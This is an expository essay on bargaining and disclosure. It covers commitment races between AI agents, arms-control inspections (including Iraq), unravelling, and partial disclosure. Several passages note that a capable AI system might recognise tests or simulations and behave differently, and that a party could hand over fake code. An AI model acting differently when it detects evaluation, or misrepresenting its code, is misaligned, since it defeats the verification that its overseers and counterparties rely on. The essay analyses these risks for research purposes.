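If a known refusal rule is so useful, both sides will want one. Suppose a strong responder binds itself to refuse anything below 62, and the proposer binds itself to offer no more than 58. Both numbers lie inside the bargaining range, and each side knows exactly what the other wants. They still go to war and destroy 20, because their commitments rule out every deal. Fearon traced some wars to the opposite problem, in which the parties could not commit to a deal.

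Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions have a strong incentive to make such commitments early. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever others have already committed to. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. An agent gains this advantage by committing before it has learned what the other will do, even if it does not commit first in time.

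Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts asking for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival standard that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents may bind themselves before they are wise enough to choose well, because waiting gives the other side time to commit. He also expects AI systems to find it much easier than people to make drastic promises they cannot break, since they could change their own code. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

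*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes that agents must hurry to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes if it refuses to look at the other's commitment until it has made its own. Two agents that commit blindly may still demand more than the whole between them, so the post proposes punishments that grow with the overlap. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%. Under the same rule, each would keep 35% if both had demanded 55%, and 20% if both had demanded 60%.

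The author later found what might be a fatal flaw. A careful agent would like to give in to a completely rigid opponent, as long as this doesn't encourage others to become rigid. It could therefore yield only to opponents that committed before they could know it would yield. But then opponents that commit blindly do well after all, and the race may start again. A commenter had already offered a different defence, that refusing a rigid opponent punishes the earlier decision to make it rigid. After finding the flaw, the author allowed that this defence might be better, but was less sure that such races end fairly. *Ultimatum Game* similarly distinguishes a robot designed to demand 90% from a field that happens to produce a poor harvest, because giving in to the robot rewards its designer, while refusing the harvest would change nothing.

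Accepting unfair offers with a set probability reduces these clashes but does not eliminate them. If the responder thinks 62 is fair and the proposer cannot go above 58, the responder can accept 58 with a probability just under two thirds, so war still follows about one time in three. The proposer then averages just under 38, slightly less than it would have kept by offering 62.

### Giving commitments time to change

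*Boomerang*, an online proposal, would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Suppose two drivers, Alice and Bob, are heading towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob does the same because he hasn't seen her commitment.

Each now has a minute to reconsider and sends a final decision that nobody can read or alter. Only the later party may make its decision depend on the earlier one's. Bob can write, "If Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine." Alice keeps hers, and Bob swerves. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment, which discourages both sides from revealing theirs early to pressure the other. Another rule lets them negotiate during the delay. They could agree that both will stop and that Bob will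 pay Alice 1 and admit defeat, which leaves her with 11 and costs him 1 in total.

The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, so it protects the slower party from disaster but doesn't discourage either party from racing to commit. As a commenter pointed out, Alice would also do better by making an irrevocable commitment outside the protocol. The proposer regards preventing this as the hardest part and hopes that a widely used system could make outside commitments harder to make or less convincing.

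In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes its next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to accept the joint plan, which binds them only if all accept. Otherwise everyone chooses freely, so incompatible promises made through the method can't both take effect. Zhu and colleagues proved that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they found that agents trained to use the method earned more than agents trained with several alternatives. The agents reveal only what they plan to do now, not the rest of their decision procedures. But the method doesn't settle how the parties divide the gain. If rejecting a plan means war, a party can still propose one that gives the other side barely more than its limit.

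### What an agent can safely show

A bargainer can safely reveal part of its decision procedure if it would welcome the other side's best response. A promise to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return is safe to reveal, and so is a rule for refusing unfair offers if the other side can still adjust its demand. Revealing the exact probabilities of acceptance also helps, because a proposer that has to guess them may make an unfair offer in the hope that the responder will accept it.

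The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. If a responder reveals its refusal rule after the proposer has irrevocably committed to 58, the disclosure only lets both sides foresee the war. A responder that has not yet settled on a rule has a reason to choose one before it studies the proposer's commitments, but it then risks making a demand that is incompatible with them. That mistake is less harmful if the rule sometimes allows the responder to accept less than it considers fair.

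An agent should keep its random draws and passwords secret even if it publishes the method that generates them. It is also dangerous for an agent to reveal that it habitually accepts the best deal left after the other side has committed, or that it considers only worst cases. But secrecy is a weak defence for such habits, because an opponent may discover them by simulating the agent or studying its past behaviour. Changing the habit protects the agent even when others can predict what it will do.

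An agent that wants the other side to believe it will refuse 55 must also prove that the program it has disclosed is the one that will respond to the offer. Kovařík and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that a party could hand over fake code, or change the real code after sharing it. A capable AI system might also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

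## When proving strength also reveals a weak point

Proving strength usually reveals other facts too. For example, inspectors who count a country's tanks also see where it keeps the fuel. Fearon lists this among the reasons governments conceal their capabilities, because disclosure might leave them militarily vulnerable or spoil their chance of a successful first strike.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they conceded little in the 1903 negotiations. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning, provided it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Sharing this might have made Russia more willing to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and a convincing account of how Japan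 planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. Fearon thought this logic plausible but noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

### A weak point in one of two places

DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a simple model of the problem, which fits the running example. Suppose the responder has a weak point, say a badly guarded fuel depot, in one of two places, and the proposer thinks each place is equally likely. The proposer can launch a surprise attack on either place, whether or not the two sides also go to war over the territory. If the attack hits the depot, the proposer gains 5 and the responder loses 15. If it hits the wrong place, the proposer loses 10.

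If the proposer is only 50% sure where the depot is, an attack would lose it 2.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. It would have to be more than two thirds sure to gain from attacking. But inspectors who come to assess the responder's army will also find the depot.

A strong responder that lets inspectors in accepts an offer of 50 but then loses 15 in the attack, which leaves it with 35. If it keeps them out, a proposer that puts the chance of a strong responder at 40% offers only 20, so the responder fights and gets 50. It therefore refuses inspection and goes to war, although it could have proved its strength.

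| | Strong responder gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, and war | 50 | 30 |
| Inspectors see the army and the depot | 35 | 55 |
| Inspectors see only the army | 50 | 50 |

Even when the proposer knew the responder's limit, it could never push the responder below 50, because the responder could always fight instead. Fighting doesn't protect the responder here, since the proposer can also attack the depot during a war.

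Even with the attack, inspection would leave the two sides with a combined 90, compared with 80 from war, so the proposer could compensate the responder and still gain. If it gave the responder 65 of the territory, the responder would have 50 after the attack and the proposer would have 40, which is 10 more than it gets from war. But the responder has to open its bases first. Once the proposer knows where the depot is, war is worth only 35 to the responder, which will then settle for 50 of the territory and absorb the attack. A promise to leave the depot alone would not help, because the proposer would still profit from attacking it. Fearon treats hidden information and the inability to commit as separate causes of war, but in this example the responder hides its strength because the proposer can't commit. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting the responder disclose only to a proposer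 that has already bound itself to a deal.

Inspection is worthwhile for a strong responder only if it has most of the bargaining power. If the two sides split the gain from avoiding war evenly, the responder gets 60 of the territory but only 45 after the attack, so it would still rather fight. If it makes the final offer, it gets 70, or 55 after the attack, so it would rather admit the inspectors. When either side might make the final offer, admitting the inspectors beats fighting only if the proposer's chance of making it is below one in four.

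The responder avoids this problem if it can show its army without showing the depot, for example by parading its troops on open ground. A strong responder then gets 50 without a war and loses nothing by proving its strength. Even if the inspectors came away 60% sure of the depot's location, the proposer would still leave it alone.

### How much inspection a treaty can bear

Countries face the same problem when they try to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states pay for arms races when a treaty could preserve the same balance of power for less. They argue that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and that with enough inspection the two sides don't need to trust each other. The usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat, therefore doesn't explain why states refuse inspection.

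Coe and Vaynman argue that a treaty has to meet two competing requirements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack (the security requirement).

In their model, one state can try to arm in secret and the other can attack to prevent it. Suppose a weak responder could make itself strong. Each attempt lowers its payoff by 2 and has an even chance of working before the proposer can react. If nothing stops the responder from trying, the proposer prefers to attack now, because war with a weak responder gives it 60 and a settlement with a strong one gives it only 50. The war would leave the responder with 20. A treaty could instead give the responder up to 40 for staying weak, and the proposer would do no worse than by attacking.

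If the responder complies, it gets 40. If it cheats, half the time it becomes strong and can then insist on 50. When an attempt fails, the inspectors may catch it, in which case the proposer attacks and the responder gets 20. Otherwise it keeps its 40. If the inspectors catch a fraction t of the failed attempts, and we ignore the small cost of waiting, cheating yields

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × [20t + 40(1 − t)] − 2 = 43 − 10t.

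The responder therefore complies if the inspectors catch at least 30% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection reveals nothing else of military value, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The two sides can make inspections thorough enough to deter cheating without making them perfect.

Now suppose the inspectors' reports also help the proposer fight, making war worth 5 more to the proposer and 5 less to the responder. The proposer will then attack unless the treaty leaves it at least 65, so the responder can get at most 35. The responder now has a smaller reward to lose and more to gain by arming, so it needs closer watching.

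| Military value of what the inspectors learn | Most the treaty can give the responder | Failed attempts the inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30% |
| 5 | 35 | 55% |
| 7 | 33 | 65% |
| 10 | 30 | No treaty works |

The treaty fails once the inspectors' knowledge is worth more than 7, because the responder can get 33 by expelling them and arming openly. Even well below that threshold, each useful secret that leaks means the treaty needs more inspection, which is likely to leak more secrets.

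How badly the two requirements conflict depends on the weapon and what surrounds it. Spies can count warships, which are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, but they would find it much harder to track cyber weapons. Inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little else, whereas an inspector looking for a small explosives test may have to search many military bases.

The Washington naval treaty fits this pattern. Battleships took years to build and everyone could see them, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspection, which Britain resisted. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

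When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections at any missile site at any time. They later realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The eventual treaty allowed much narrower ones. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, which let the Soviets show they were complying without revealing the design of their other missiles.

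Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in conflicts that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though it may not have caused all of that spending. Officials who dislike inspections for other reasons can also cite security. Soviet leaders, for example, eventually decided that their own generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets.

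### Iraq and the inspectors

The most damaging of these failures may be Iraq's. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to stop these programmes, which were no longer running. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had proved that it had disarmed.

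Only very intrusive inspections could have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes. It had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But while the United States was demanding access, it was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Saddam lived in palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without also studying his security.

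According to Coe and Vaynman, almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

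In December 1998 the chief inspector, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew his staff. American and British forces then attacked Iraq for four days. Conversino (2005) explains in *Operation DESERT FOX* that the planners benefited from what the inspectors had learned over several years about Iraq's weapons and security apparatus. The inspectors had recorded where in the missile plants Iraq kept equipment that would be especially hard to replace under sanctions.

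The attackers hit 97 sites, of which only 11 belonged to the weapons industry. Another 18 were security targets, including units of the Special Republican Guard, and 20 were command centres. According to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1999), the targets included the Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam.

This doesn't show that anyone sent the inspectors to pick targets. The planners also had other sources, including years of patrols over Iraq's no-fly zones, which had taught them about its air defences. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors has to consider how others could use their findings, whatever the inspectors intend.

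The attack also ended the inspections that had given the United States information about Iraq, and inspectors did not return for four years. Conversino reports that former Iraqi officials later said they had been satisfied with the outcome, because if they had to live under sanctions, they preferred to do so without inspections. A side that exploits what it has learned may learn nothing more, which gives it some reason for restraint. In the depot example, the proposer has no such reason because the two sides never meet again.

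### Who else is listening

Saddam later gave a different reason for keeping the inspectors out. After his capture, he talked at length with an American interrogator, George Piro. The FBI (2004) kept notes, which Battle (2009) published in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*. Saddam told Piro that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he refused inspections. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage. He pointed to his own arm and said that a blow to the forearm does far less harm than one to the elbow or wrist.

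Saddam faced the depot problem with a third party involved. He thought Iraq could survive another American attack, but he considered Iran the greater danger because it bordered Iraq and might try to annex its south. He readmitted the inspectors only when war with the United States looked imminent, which was too late to prevent it.

Many people have drawn the stronger conclusion that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer's inspectors, who searched Iraq after the invasion, found a policy of deliberate ambiguity aimed mainly at deterring Iran. Until late 2002, many of Iraq's senior officers did not know whether the country had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that no evidence supports the deterrence explanation, that plenty contradicts it, and that Saddam was protecting himself and his regime.

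The FBI's notes offer some support for the Iranian motive. Saddam said that Iraq could not afford to look weak to its enemies, Iran above all. But he was a prisoner talking to his captors, and he may have preferred to appear concerned with defending Iraq rather than afraid of a coup. In the same conversation he recalled using a telephone only twice since 1990 and never staying in one place for more than a day, because he knew what American technology could do. That fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation better. He may well have feared both Iran and a coup, and the inspections risked helping either Iran or coup plotters attack him.

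Disclosure can also harm relations between allies. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and British ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. Inspections intended to reassure a rival could therefore have made France lose confidence in Britain.

A proposer's promise not to exploit a weak point is less useful if others can also learn where the weak point is. Suppose the proposer has bound itself never to attack the depot and to split the gain from peace evenly, so that a strong responder gets 60 by proving its strength. A hostile neighbour that learned where the depot is could do the same 15 of damage. Without such an attack, the responder gains 10 compared with war, so it should admit the inspectors only if the chance that the neighbour finds out and attacks is below two thirds. If the proposer instead makes a final offer of 50,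 the responder gains nothing over war, so any chance of such an attack makes fighting the better choice.

A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else it learned secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust the inspector to report cheating and keep spies out. The UN commission in Iraq was supposed to be neutral, but it did not keep spies out.

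### Proof and vulnerability in neural networks

For an AI system, proving a strength without revealing a weakness may be even harder. Suppose a responder acts through an AI agent and wants to prove that the agent will honour an agreement, or will refuse any offer below 60. A statement from the agent would be cheap talk. The responder could instead hand over the agent's code and its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training and uses to compute its output. In their 2023 paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the transparency needed for such proof.

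Coe and Vaynman's question about what else a state keeps in the same place raises a problem for neural networks. An army can store its fuel away from its barracks, but a network's intentions can't be stored separately, because the same weights produce its promises, its bargaining limits and its mistakes. Anyone with a working copy can simulate its replies to offers and threats. They can also look for inputs that make it malfunction, which is generally easier with the weights than without them. A weakness found in the copy will usually be present in the original.

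The recipient might gain all this without getting the proof it asked for. Nobody can simply read a network's intentions off its weights, so the recipient would have to infer them from tests, which a capable system might recognise as tests. Inspecting a network could therefore reveal its weak points and still leave its intentions in doubt, whereas inspecting an army reveals its depot but at least proves its strength.

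Repairing the damage is also difficult for a developer. A country can move its depot after the inspectors leave and still have the army they counted, but retraining a network to remove a weakness changes its weights, so evidence about the old version may no longer apply. Copies of the weights can also spread easily to third parties, and the developer can't recall them.

These concerns don't apply equally to every system. Some developers publish their models' weights, so giving those weights to a rival reveals nothing new. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for open societies for a similar reason. A responder could also use the network only to communicate and put its refusal rule in a short, separate program. It could then show the proposer the program and keep the weights secret, but it would still have to prove that the network could not override the program.

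## Whether silence gives the secret away, and how much to disclose

A weak responder may give itself away by staying silent. If strong responders open their bases to inspectors, the proposer will take a closed base as a sign of weakness, and the weak responder will lose its information rent. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and it is the strongest reason to think that withholding cannot last.

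### The unravelling argument

In a simple example, five sellers have goods worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each seller knows the value of its own good, but buyers know only the five possible values and pay what they expect a good to be worth. If nobody discloses anything, every good sells for the average, 60. The seller of the best good can do better by proving that it is worth 100. Buyers then know that the remaining goods are worth 80 at most, so the price for a silent seller falls to 50, and the seller with the good worth 80 proves its value too. That lowers the price for silent sellers to 40, so the next seller discloses, and the price continues to fall to 30 and then 20. Only the seller of the worst good has no reason to disclose, and buyers can then infer from its silence that its good is worth 20.

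This works only if proof is possible and free, buyers know that every seller could supply it, and each seller gains by being told apart from those below it. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point to a further assumption, that the other side can adjust its response finely enough to reward any small improvement in the news.

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the argument to the running example. They write that if there is no weak point to hide, a strong responder prefers to prove its strength, so the proposer can conclude that a silent responder is weak.

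### A strong responder may have nothing to gain

A strong responder facing a final offer has no reason to prefer disclosure, because it gets 50 whether or not it discloses. Unravelling doesn't start in this case because it requires the best type, here the strong responder, to gain from disclosing.

The outcome depends on how many strong responders disclose, a choice that makes no difference to their own payoffs. Suppose 70 of 100 responders are strong and 30 are weak. If none of them discloses, the proposer offers everyone 50, and each weak responder keeps a rent of 30. If 25 strong responders disclose, 45 of the 75 silent responders are strong, and at that share, 60%, the proposer is indifferent between offering them 50 and offering them 20. If 30 disclose, the proposer offers the silent responders only 20. The weak accept, but the 40 silent strong responders go to war, although there would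 have been no war if nobody had disclosed. If all 70 disclose, there is no war and the weak get 20.

A small change breaks the tie. Any harm from inspection keeps a strong responder silent, while a little bargaining power leads it to disclose. If the responder makes the final offer one time in ten, a strong responder that has proved its strength averages 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52. A proposer who still doubted the responder's strength would concede less than 70, so the strong responder gains by disclosing. Silence then reveals weakness, and a weak responder averages only 22.

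Bargaining power has this effect because the responder's secret is how strong it is, which also determines what the proposer would get from war. A secret about the responder's own costs would be different. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues consider a buyer who sometimes names the price herself. When she does, she offers the lowest price the seller would take, whatever the product is worth to her, so proving her valuation does not help. Proving it matters only when the seller names the price, and then she loses the whole gain.

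### When proof is costly or might not exist

The economists Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied what happens when disclosure has a cost. Suppose sellers' goods are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and proving a good's value costs 10. If sellers whose goods are worth less than t stay silent, they receive t/2 on average, which is the average value of their goods. A seller whose good is worth exactly t would get t − 10 by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 20, so the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent and the rest disclose.

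Sometimes a party stays silent because the proof would also reveal something else it wants to hide. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, give conditions under which all private information comes out, and examples in which it does not. In one example that DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, a firm doesn't want to reveal a secret technology that gives it a competitive advantage, so its other private information stays hidden too. The responder with the badly guarded fuel depot keeps inspectors out for the same reason.

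Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is also safer when others cannot be sure the silent party has any proof. Suppose half of the sellers have none, and their goods are worth 50 on average. Buyers cannot tell them from sellers who are hiding proof of a low value. The price for a silent seller settles at about 41, and every seller with proof of a lower value stays silent.

The same kind of doubt can protect a weak responder. In the case with 70 strong responders and 30 weak ones, at least 45 of the strong ones must stay silent for the proposer to keep offering 50. It makes no difference to the proposer whether the silent ones can't admit inspectors or choose not to. A weak responder therefore benefits if strong ones often have no way to prove their strength.

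An agent can also avoid having anything to disclose. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who investigates a question in private before reporting to someone she wants to influence. If she can prove news good enough to improve her position, everything she learns becomes known in equilibrium, so her influence comes from choosing what to learn. Unravelling still occurs, but it may reveal little if she chose to learn little.

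All of this assumes that the other side infers the worst from silence. Ali and colleagues note that some receivers may be too naive to make that inference.

### Who wants to pass for whom

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, give a general test for whether full disclosure can last. They represent each type as a dot, with an arrow from one type to another if the first would gain by passing for the second. A worst-case type in a group is one that no other member wants to pass for. If every group of types has one, the other side can treat any vague statement as coming from the worst-case type among those able to make it, so nobody gains by being vague. Every group has a worst-case type as long as the arrows never form a cycle.

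Each type also needs suitable evidence, though it doesn't have to prove exactly what it is. In the simplest case, where everyone wants to seem as strong as possible, each type only has to prove that it is at least as strong as it really is. A country with 500 tanks, for example, can parade them all to prove that it has at least 500.

The running example has a single arrow, from weak to strong, so full disclosure can be an equilibrium there despite the tie. But the theorem only establishes that such an equilibrium exists, and this example also has one in which nobody discloses.

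When the secret is the location of a weak point, the types that want to be mistaken for one another form a cycle. A responder whose depot is in the north wants the proposer to think it is in the south, and vice versa, so that an attack would miss. Neither is a worst-case type, so no single assumption about a silent responder's depot would make both types regret their silence.

The distinction seems to matter to real people too. In laboratory games, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (*Communication with Evidence in the Lab*) found that receivers did better when there were no cycles, while senders did better when there were. Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and sent vague messages otherwise.

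Unravelling can also stop partway when a secret has more than one dimension. In an appendix, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors are camped on a square mountain. Two coordinates between 0 and 1 give the camp's position, and the smaller one measures both the warriors' strength and their distance from the village. Enemy paratroopers want to land near the warriors, while the village wants them to land as far from home as possible. If the village keeps the position secret, the paratroopers aim for the average of the places where the camp might be. Villages with a strength above about 0.38 reveal the position, and the rest stay silent. A weak camp has one small coordinate, but the other may be large, so the average position of the silent camps has both coordinates at about 0.38. That is as far from the village as the strongest silent camp, so even that camp's village gains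 nothing by revealing its position. In the market with five sellers, the average was always worse than the best silent seller's good, so that seller always had a reason to speak.

### When the other side has few possible replies

When a customer can only buy or not buy, a seller with an excellent product gains nothing by distinguishing itself from sellers with good ones if the customer buys from all of them. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, use this case to show how unravelling can fail even if proof is free and everyone knows it exists.

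Shishkin and colleagues give an example in which a customer has three choices. A product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The customer buys nothing if she expects a quality below 1/2, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and the product with an add-on if she expects at least 3/4. Suppose the seller profits only from the add-on. If it always proved the exact quality, it would sell the add-on a quarter of the time. If it instead proves only that the quality is at least 1/2, whenever that is true, the customer expects 3/4 and buys the add-on, so the seller sells it half the time. Sellers at the top of this range gain nothing by proving more, because they already sell the add-on, and those below 1/2 cannot supply the proof.

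A proposer facing two types of responder is in much the same position as this customer. The proposer can name any number, but only 20 and 50 are sensible offers. When most responders are strong, a strong one gets the higher offer without having to prove its strength.

### Proving a range

A buyer facing a seller who names a final price has more to lose from full disclosure than a strong responder does, because silence usually leaves her with some gain. But she may be able to prove something less precise than her exact valuation. In their work on personalised pricing, Ali and colleagues show that this can be better for her than either full disclosure or silence.

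The earlier buyer's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, which we now measure from 0 to 1. If she proves nothing, the seller charges 1/2 and earns 1/4 on average. She buys half the time and gains 1/4 on average when she does, so her overall average gain is 1/8. If she proves her exact valuation, the seller earns 1/2 on average and she gains nothing.

Now suppose the buyer can prove only that her valuation lies between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. In the top range, a seller that charges p makes a sale with probability 2(1 − p) and earns an average of 2p(1 − p), which falls as p rises above 1/2. The seller therefore charges 1/2 and sells to every buyer in the range. Each lower range is a smaller copy of this one, so the seller always charges the bottom of the range and always makes a sale.

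To find the average price P, note that half of all buyers are in the top range and pay 1/2. The other half face the same arrangement at half the scale and pay P/2 on average. So

P = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × P/2,

which gives P = 1/3. This is the seller's average profit. The average valuation is 1/2, so buyers keep 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 pays 1/2, the same as before. A buyer with a valuation of 0.4 now pays 1/4, whereas she could not have bought if everyone had stayed silent. No buyer is worse off, and the seller gains too.

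The buyer at 0.8 would like to claim a lower range, but she can't prove a false claim. She could prove a narrower range, such as 0.7 to 0.9, but the seller would assume her valuation was the highest in that range and charge 0.9. The arrangement also holds when the seller is somewhat unsure whether buyers have proof. Buyers without proof pay 1/2, and no buyer with proof gains by pretending to lack it.

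Narrower ranges would leave buyers with less. If the bottom of each range is a fraction r of the top, the average price is r/(1 + r). At r = 0.9 this is about 0.47, so buyers keep less than 0.03 on average. With wider ranges, where r is below 1/2, the seller charges more than the bottom of the range and loses some sales. Halving (r = 1/2) is therefore the best that buyers can do by proving an unbroken range, at least when valuations are evenly spread.

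Buyers can do better still if they can prove that their valuation lies in one of several separate ranges without revealing which. Suppose a group has nine buyers who value the product at about 0.1 and one who values it at about 0.9. The seller earns 1 by charging all ten 0.1, but only 0.9 by charging 0.9 and selling to one. It therefore sets the low price, and the buyer with the high valuation benefits from being grouped with the others.

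In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues compare voluntary disclosure with an ideal in which an outsider knows every agent's type and commits in advance to what the other side will learn. They prove that voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any average payoffs the outsider could achieve, provided that no type gains by being fully known, every possible statement has a worst-case type, and types and payoffs vary smoothly. In this market, the seller must average at least the 1/4 it could earn without information, and the two sides together can get at most 1/2, so buyers can average anything from 0 to almost 1/4.

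| What buyers prove | Buyers' average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Their exact valuation | 0 | 1/2 |
| A range whose top is twice its bottom | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The best combination of separate ranges | almost 1/4 | about 1/4 |

Ali and colleagues credit Vincent Glode, Christian Opp and Xingtan Zhang with showing earlier, in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (2018), that an informed party can gain from disclosure.

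### Ranges in the running example

With three types of responder, partial disclosure is possible. The types are equally likely, and their limits are again 20, 35 and 50. If nobody discloses, the proposer offers 35 and strong responders fight.

If only strong responders prove that they are strong, the proposer knows that a silent responder is a weak or middle type. Offering 20 would yield the proposer an average of (80 + 45) / 2 = 62.5, while offering 35 yields 65, so it still offers 35. If middle and strong responders both prove only that they are not weak, offering them 35 would yield an average of (65 + 30) / 2 = 47.5, while offering 50 yields 50, so the proposer offers 50. Silent responders must then be weak, so they get 20.

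| What responders disclose | Weak gets | Middle gets | Strong gets | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 35 | 50 (by fighting) | 53.3 |
| Everything | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Only strong responders prove their type | 35 | 35 | 50 | 60 |
| Middle and strong responders prove they are not weak | 20 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Both kinds of partial disclosure prevent every war and leave responders with an average of 40, compared with 35 under full disclosure, but they differ in which responders earn the rent. A middle responder would prefer the second kind but cannot bring it about alone. If the proposer expects only strong responders to prove their strength, it can infer that a responder proving only that it is not weak is a middle one, and offer it 35.

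Strong responders still get 50 whatever they do, so both arrangements depend on the same tie as before. Disclosing ranges preserves the rents of weaker types but gives the strongest type no reason to take part.

### When ranges are not available

With only two types, a responder has no claim to make between "weak" and "weak or strong". If 40 responders are strong and 60 are weak, the proposer offers 20 and the strong ones fight. An outsider who knew every responder's type could publicly identify 34 of the weak ones and leave the other 26 hidden among the strong. Just over 60% of the unidentified responders would then be strong, and the proposer would offer them 50. There would be no war, weak responders would average 33 instead of 20, and the proposer would still average about 60. But responders could not arrange this by voluntary disclosure, because no weak responder would admit its weakness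 and get 20 while other weak responders kept quiet and got 50. Ali and colleagues give a similar example with two types of buyer, and prove that the difficulty fades when there are many types and each is rare.

Technology can also limit people to disclosing everything or nothing. Ali and colleagues compare this to privacy rules that let a shopper either accept tracking or refuse it. Every shopper whose valuation is above the price for untracked customers refuses, because a seller that could track her would take her whole gain. The untracked group therefore always includes everyone with a high valuation, and its price never falls below 1/2. A responder faces the same choice when inspectors would see the whole base or a rival would receive a complete copy of a neural network.

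Somebody therefore has to produce evidence that proves only a range. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could certify that a customer's income or age lies within certain limits without passing on the underlying data. The customer would have to trust the intermediary, which would see all of that data.

Even with the right evidence, both sides need to interpret each statement the same way. A buyer who can prove that her valuation lies between 1/4 and 1/2 benefits only if the seller expects everyone in that range to prove the same thing. If the seller expects exact figures, it may infer from the range that her valuation is 1/2 and charge her that.

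Insurance raises the same problem. Since 2008, American law has barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Ali and colleagues point out that customers might gain if they could prove that a result was one of several possibilities, but they might also end up having to reveal everything, in which case a ban would be better for them. The outcome depends on what insurers come to expect, which no customer can determine alone.

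## Ways to disclose without being exploited

A responder that reveals its information before the proposer has promised anything has to trust the proposer not to exploit it. The responder can avoid this through conditional disclosure, in which it reveals its information only after the proposer has bound itself to a stated deal or to a stated limit on how it will use the information.

### Signing the deal before the inspection

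Suppose the responder with the badly guarded fuel depot has a 40% chance of being strong. Without disclosure, the proposer offers 20, a strong responder fights, and the proposer averages 60. Suppose instead that the proposer first commits to give 55 to a responder that proves it is strong and 20 to any other, and never to attack the depot. A strong responder then admits the inspectors and gets 55 instead of the 50 it would get by fighting. A weak one gets 20 either way. The proposer's average rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66.

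The deal needs both proof of the responder's strength and the proposer's promise not to attack the depot. If the proposer had to take the responder's word, every responder would claim to be strong and the proposer would average 45. If the proposer were still free to attack the depot, a strong responder would end up with 55 − 15 = 40 and would rather fight.

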